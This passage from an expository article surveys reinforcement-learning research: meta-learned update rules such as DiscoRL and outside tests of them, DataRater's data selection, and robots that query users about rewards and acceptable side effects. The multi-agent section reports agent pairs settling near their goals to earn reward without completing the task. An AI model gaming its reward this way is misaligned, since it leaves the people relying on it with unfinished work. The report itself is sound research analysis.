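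Each agent outputs a policy and two prediction vectors with no preset meaning. One vector, *y*, depends on the observation, and the other, *z*, depends on both the observation and the action. The agent also produces two outputs whose meaning the designers fixed, an estimate of each action's value and a further prediction about its policy. DiscoRL therefore uses a conventional value estimate, which the 2020 rule did not.

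The update rule is again a recurrent network running backward over short stretches of experience, here called the meta-network. For every step it outputs a target policy π̂ and target predictions ŷ and ẑ. The agent then adjusts its parameters to reduce

distance(π̂, π) + distance(ŷ, *y*) + distance(ẑ, *z*) + a loss for the two fixed outputs

Here π̂ is a complete set of action probabilities, whereas in the 2020 rule it was a single number for how strongly to favor the action taken.

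The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with the same meta-network. The outer algorithm estimates how well the updated agents perform, differentiates back through a window of their updates, and adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. After this discovery phase, the weights stay fixed and the meta-network can train new agents in other environments.

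Oh and colleagues produced two rules, Disco57 and Disco103, each named after the number of environments used to discover it. The Atari figure in the table is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, scaled so that 1 is human level.

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery environments | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 |
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
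| Computing | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen (generated game levels) | Above earlier published methods | Higher, but not a transfer test |
| Crafter (survival game) | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | Third on a 2021 competition's leaderboard | Higher |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero, a leading planning system |

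Disco57's score of 13.86 on Atari beat every earlier published rule, but the outer algorithm had trained it on those same games. Researchers have also tuned hand-designed algorithms on Atari for years, so the comparison is less unfair than it sounds. The results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack are better evidence of a general algorithm, since Disco57 had no training on any of them. Disco103 shows that more varied training environments helped, although it also used nearly twice as many core-hours.

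The predictions acquired their own meanings. They often spiked before large rewards and contained information about how random the policy would soon become. Changes to later predictions strongly affected the targets for earlier steps, so bootstrapping had again emerged in the rule.

### Two outside tests in November 2026

Oh and colleagues released the code and the weights of Disco103, so outsiders could test both the discovery procedure and the finished rule. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether discovery needs human-designed games by replacing them with 16 artificial environments in which randomly weighted networks determine what happens next and what earns a reward. Discovery started from random weights and used 224.8 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours, whereas Disco57 reached its best rule after roughly 34 billion steps.

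The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six human-designed ones. It scored lower than DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm from the 2010s, on most of them. The table gives mean scores on the human-designed games for five agents per method, each trained for 4 million steps.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
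| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q\*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six games, and on Breakout it barely improved on an untrained rule. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard used small networks that took the console's memory as input, whereas DiscoRL's agents had large image networks and 200 million steps per game. But it suggests that Disco103 isn't a safe replacement for DQN when the agent is small and training is short.

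In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on cooperation with a partner that is also learning, a setting its discovery phase didn't include. They compared it with MAPPO, a standard policy gradient method for teams, in more than 1,800 runs on simulated robots and the cooking game Overcooked. In a navigation task where two agents had to stand on their goals at the same time, Disco103's team return was 1.10 below MAPPO's after about 131,000 steps, but 0.09 above it after about a million.

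The completion rates look much worse for Disco103. At a million steps, its teams finished the navigation task 68% of the time, against 95% for MAPPO, and with unfamiliar partners the rates were 46% and 95%. Luo and Li attribute this to pairs that settled for getting near their goals, which earns reward without completing the task. When the partner learned from separate experience, Disco103's completion rate with unfamiliar partners rose to 56%. In Overcooked, Disco103 scored higher than MAPPO with unfamiliar partners, 9.96 against 2.99, because MAPPO's teams had developed habits that made them collide with anyone else. Disco103 can evidently learn alongside another learner, but on navigation it isn't yet a good substitute for a method designed for teams.

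### Biased gradients and rival searches

The lifetime rewards, the discovered questions and both learned update rules all depend on a shortened chain of updates, since a full lifetime wouldn't fit in memory. This biases the meta-gradient, which leaves out η's effect on the parameters after the cut. Veeriah and colleagues measured the effect of chain length in a grid world where the agent's features came only from discovered questions. With a chain of one or two updates, the agent learned nothing useful. Longer chains generally helped, up to 25 updates, but 50 did worse than 25, possibly because the gradient becomes noisier as the chain grows. A designer has to find a workable length by trial.

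A different bias comes from reusing data. The 2018 reward method scored the updated policy on the same episode that had produced the update, and Xu and colleagues warned that this could cause problems in highly random environments. If the commuter hits light traffic in town, that trip pushes the policy toward the town road and is then used to score the change, which makes the change look better than it is. Xu and colleagues' method and Veeriah's work on options scored the update on other experience.

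Other researchers avoid meta-gradients. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an evolutionary search that mutates loss functions, trains agents with each candidate and keeps the best. Starting from human-designed algorithms such as DQN, the search found good candidates after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days on ordinary processors. Using simple training environments reduced the computation needed.

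*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding algorithms, including asking a language model to propose them. In an experiment on learned variants of PPO, the language model's proposals did significantly worse than the other methods on tasks like those used in the search, but best on unfamiliar tasks. This is probably because the proposals stayed close to PPO, which people had designed to work on a wide range of tasks. The result is a serious challenge to learned update rules, which are valued mainly because they carry over to new environments. But it is one experiment on one component of an algorithm, and it doesn't show that a language model could match DiscoRL.

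The discovery of DiscoRL was also only partly automatic, because people still chose the agent's outputs, the form of the loss and the outer algorithm. Its strongest results are on games with a limited set of discrete actions.

### DataRater and the choice of training data

The meta-gradient also has uses outside reinforcement learning. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, used a meta-gradient to decide which texts a language model should train on. A rating network gives each text *x* a score φ(*x*), and the text's weight in a training batch is

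w(*x*) = e^(φ(*x*)) / (sum of e^(φ) over the batch)

The language model takes two training steps with these weights. The outer algorithm then measures the model's prediction error on held-out text and differentiates back through both steps to improve the ratings. Two steps worked about as well as four or eight, but in Veeriah's grid world two steps were useless. After this phase, the rating network discards the lowest-rated texts.

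Calian and colleagues trained the rating network with language models of 400 million parameters and tested it on models of up to a billion. On the least filtered collections of text, it cut the computing needed to match ordinary training by up to 46.6%, after accounting for the computing used to rate the texts. On the heavily filtered C4 collection, the gains were minor. Training the rating network takes about 58% as much computing as training a billion-parameter model, so even in the best case it saves computing overall only if it is used for at least two such models. Oh is one of the paper's 12 authors, but Singh isn't. Calian and colleagues credit their meta-gradient method to Xu, van Hasselt and Silver.

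## Agents that do not know what their users want

Every method so far needs a task reward that the designer can compute, such as a game score or a count of worms. A person who sends a robot to turn off a switch usually has no such formula. The person also cares about the carpet and the cat but mentions only the switch. An agent faces *reward uncertainty* when it has several candidate reward functions and doesn't know which one describes what its user wants.

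### What a question is worth

The agent can ask, but questions take up the user's time. The expected value of a question is the best result the agent can expect if it asks, minus the best it can expect if it doesn't. Suppose the user wants plan A with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.4, and the right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. An agent that acts at once picks A and gets 6 on average, while one that asks first always picks the right plan and gets 10. The question is worth 4, so the agent should ask if the user's time is worth less than that.

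The answer "A" changes nothing, because the agent would have picked A anyway. All of the question's value comes from the answer "B", which has probability 0.4 and raises the result from 0 to 10. A question has no value if its answer can't change the agent's plan, even if the agent learns a lot from it.

Robert Cohn worked on this problem before Shun Zhang. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues had the agent ask the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting the cost of asking, or ask nothing if no question had a positive net gain. This method is optimal if the agent can ask only one question and then commits to a policy. In a nine-state grid where the agent could ask about the reward of one state, the chosen question raised the return by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random question and 1.34 for the best single question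 in hindsight. In a smaller task, the chosen question was only slightly better than a random one.

The agent has to work out a new plan for every possible answer to every possible question, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, reduced the number of questions the agent has to consider. If the only restriction is that a question has *k* possible answers, the agent loses nothing by considering only questions that ask the user to pick a favorite from *k* decisions.

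Users may be unable to answer such a question. In *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, Cohn (2016) therefore had the agent work out which question it would ask if it could ask anything, then look for a permitted question that would help resolve the same dilemma. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh studied how an agent should behave while it waits for a slow answer.

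### Asking the user to choose a policy

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, gave a robot a list of candidate reward functions with probabilities and let it ask one multiple-choice question. Each option is a policy, and the user picks the one that does best under the user's own reward. The score of a set of options is

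score = Σ P(*r*) × (return under *r* of the best policy in the set)

where the sum runs over the candidate rewards *r*. The robot starts with the best policy for the average reward, then repeatedly adds the policy that raises the score most. In the example above, it starts with plan A, for a score of 6, and adding plan B raises the score to 10. The robot finds each new policy by solving an optimization problem, so it doesn't have to list every policy. This greedy method guarantees at least 75% of the best possible score with two options, and at least 63% with any number.

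A policy covers every state, which is too much for most people to compare, so the robot shows the user short paths from a common starting point. It chooses the starting point whose paths should reveal most about which full policy the user would have picked. This way of choosing comes from Cohn's dissertation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a rock-collecting task with five or ten candidate rewards. With two options, it beat one earlier method that maximized the change in the robot's beliefs and another that maximized the difference between paths. Its advantage shrank as the number of options grew.

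A driving task shows where the advantage comes from. Some of the candidate users wanted to avoid other cars, and one wanted to hit them. The method that selected different paths compared driving in the far left lane with driving in the far right lane, but this comparison doesn't reveal whether the user wants a collision.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that can ask which side effects its user accepts. Earlier researchers had proposed penalizing all side effects. Singh had presented the work in 2017 at a workshop on aligned artificial intelligence, under the title *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*.

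The robot describes the world through features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. It may change *free* features, such as its own location, and must never change *locked* ones. It doesn't know which of these two groups the remaining features belong to. It then takes four steps:

1. It treats every unknown feature as locked and finds the best policy that changes no locked feature.
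2. It finds the unknown features that matter. It plans as if all of them were free and notes which ones the plan changes. It then locks combinations of those features, plans again and adds any others that the new plans change, until no more appear.
3. For every possible question about *k* of these features, it computes the worst-case regret. This is the most by which another *k*-feature question could have led to a better result, whatever the user's wishes turn out to be.
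4. It asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret and plans again with the answer.

In the example office, the quickest route to the switch crosses a carpet. If the carpet is locked, the robot moves a box and opens a door. If that box is locked too, it moves a second box instead, and if both boxes are locked, it walks around them but still opens the door. The carpet, the two boxes and the door are therefore relevant. A third box and another closed door are not, because no optimal plan changes them. The four relevant features have 16 combinations of locked and unlocked, and a pruning rule let the robot skip planning for 11 of them.

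Suppose the known safe route takes 20 minutes, the carpet route 8 and the door route 12, and the robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes 20 minutes instead of 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet. The robot then takes 20 minutes instead of 8, a regret of 12. Under the regret rule, the robot asks about the carpet because the worst-case regret is smaller.

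This rule ignores how likely the user is to say yes. If users allow the carpet 5% of the time and the door 95% of the time, asking about the carpet saves 0.6 minutes on average and asking about the door saves 7.6. The robot still asks about the carpet, which is reasonable only if it has no idea what the user will say.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, where crossing a carpet carried no penalty but crossing other cells usually did. Their algorithm found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret in every case they could check by exhaustive search, and it ran much faster than the search. A greedy alternative did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap was largest when each question could cover four carpets and all ten mattered.

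Using shortcuts to choose a question can make the question less useful, but the robot stays just as safe because its final policy still leaves alone every feature that the user hasn't released.

### When the robot has no safe policy

The 2018 method requires a safe policy to start from, which it then improves. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that requirement. The robot knows the probability that each feature is free, and it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, trying to ask as few questions as possible.

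Suppose one route to the switch changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and the other two with probability 0.6 each. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be free on the most likely route asks about feature 2 or 3 first, and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because if that feature is locked, both routes are impossible and the robot can stop.

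Zhang's simpler rule scores each feature by how much asking about it should help with both goals. There is no safe route if feature 1 is locked or if features 2 and 3 are both locked. Learning that feature 1 is free removes one of these two obstacles, while learning that it is locked rules out both routes. Feature 1 therefore scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each.

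The rule can be inefficient when a safe policy is unlikely. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1 each, the rule still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule, which accounts for how likely a safe policy is, starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09.

Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on 6×6 grids with walls and up to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. With either rule, the agent asked nearly as few questions as with the optimal method, which took about 41 seconds to choose each question when there were 14 carpets. The second rule came slightly closer to the optimum than the first but took slightly longer. Some simpler rules also did well when nearly all carpets were likely to be free, or nearly all locked.

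### Learning from corrections

An agent can also learn what a person wants by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behavior, but behavior in a single task isn't enough to identify the reward, because infinitely many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. Suppose a commuter takes the road through town although the ring road is 10 minutes faster. The town road is evidently worth at least 10 extra minutes to the commuter, but it could be worth 11 or 500. An agent that copies the commuter does well on this trip, but can't determine which road the commuter would prefer when roadworks add 15 minutes to the town road.

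Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considered a series of tasks for the same person. In each, the reward is θ* + *R*. The agent knows *R*, which covers the job at hand, such as parking a car. It doesn't know θ*, which covers lasting preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, and is the same in every task. Two candidates for θ* lead to the same optimal behavior in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant, so enough varied tasks can reveal everything about θ* that affects optimal behavior.

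If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ* quickly. It could vary the time difference between the commuter's two roads to narrow down the difference at which the commuter switches. Amin and colleagues do this for all states at once, so the number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states. Every demonstration halves the possible error, so if each state's value lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all the values to within 0.01. In general, reducing the error to at most ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations.

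Most users wouldn't want to perform a series of artificial tasks. In the other version, tasks arrive in any order, possibly the worst order for the agent. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person corrects it only if it falls short of the optimum by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of possible values for θ* and acts as if the center were correct. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining half.

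With *d* unknown values, each correction shrinks the volume by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(*d*+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because values close enough to θ* always survive. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε)

or O(*d*² log(*d*/ε)). For ten unknown values and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 corrections, far more than most people would put up with, although it is a worst-case bound. Amin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm must sometimes make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* log(1/ε). A better algorithm might therefore replace *d*² with *d*, but couldn't remove the dependence on *d*. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, the bound grows to roughly *d*²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

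The bound limits the number of mistakes, but the agent may never identify θ*. If the same task keeps coming back, the agent can copy the first correction each time and learn nothing more. The approach also allows mistakes that Zhang's robot would avoid by asking first, and limiting their total number helps little when a single mistake can break a vase.

### How far the assumptions hold

All of these results assume that the person answers or corrects the agent accurately. Zhang and colleagues assumed that users know their own preferences and answer accordingly, and that the robot knows how users choose an answer. If the user in the example with plans A and B answers wrongly 10% of the time, the question is worth 3 instead of 4, and at 40% it is worth nothing. At 50%, an agent that trusts the answer expects 5, less than the 6 it would get without asking. A mistaken correction to Amin's agent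 can remove the true θ* from the ellipsoid, and then the bound no longer holds.

The work on side effects also assumes that the robot starts with the right list of features and that the user understands them. If the list doesn't include the cat, the robot will never ask whether the cat may get out. The robot also treats the user's answers as independent, so it learns nothing about one box from being allowed to move another. The assumption that the list is complete is probably the hardest to satisfy in an ordinary home.

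Computation is another limit. In the worst case, the 2017 method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of candidate rewards, and the 2018 method may need a separate plan for every combination of relevant features. Ten features could require 1,024 plans, and 30 could require more than a billion. Amin's method doesn't need a short list of candidates, but its reward must be a weighted sum of known features.

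### Later work on reward uncertainty

*Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of human help during learning, cites work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both cite the 2017 paper and its unpublished 2016 predecessor by Amin and Singh. These citations show that researchers kept working on the problem, but not that anyone adopted the ellipsoid method. It is unclear how much work from 2025 and 2026 builds on Amin's or Zhang's algorithms.

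For language models, researchers took a different approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's judgments and then use it to supply the reward for training the language model, so nobody has to list candidate rewards or features. A single reward model doesn't show how uncertain it is, but researchers can estimate this by comparing several, which disagree more where they are less reliable.

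Zhang returned to reward uncertainty in this form with *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes ways to build such a group of reward models with less computation than training each one separately. It cites 2022 work by Gleave and Irving that used groups of reward models for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask people about. Gleave and Irving's work is much closer to Zhang's Michigan research than the 2024 paper, which is about building the models.

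Apart from the 2024 paper, Zhang's later work is mostly on other subjects. Zhang, by then at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, listed code generation and circuit design alongside human feedback as research topics. Amin was already at Google Research when the 2017 paper appeared. The University of Michigan list includes no later paper by Amin and Singh together, but Amin may have done further work on the subject without Singh.
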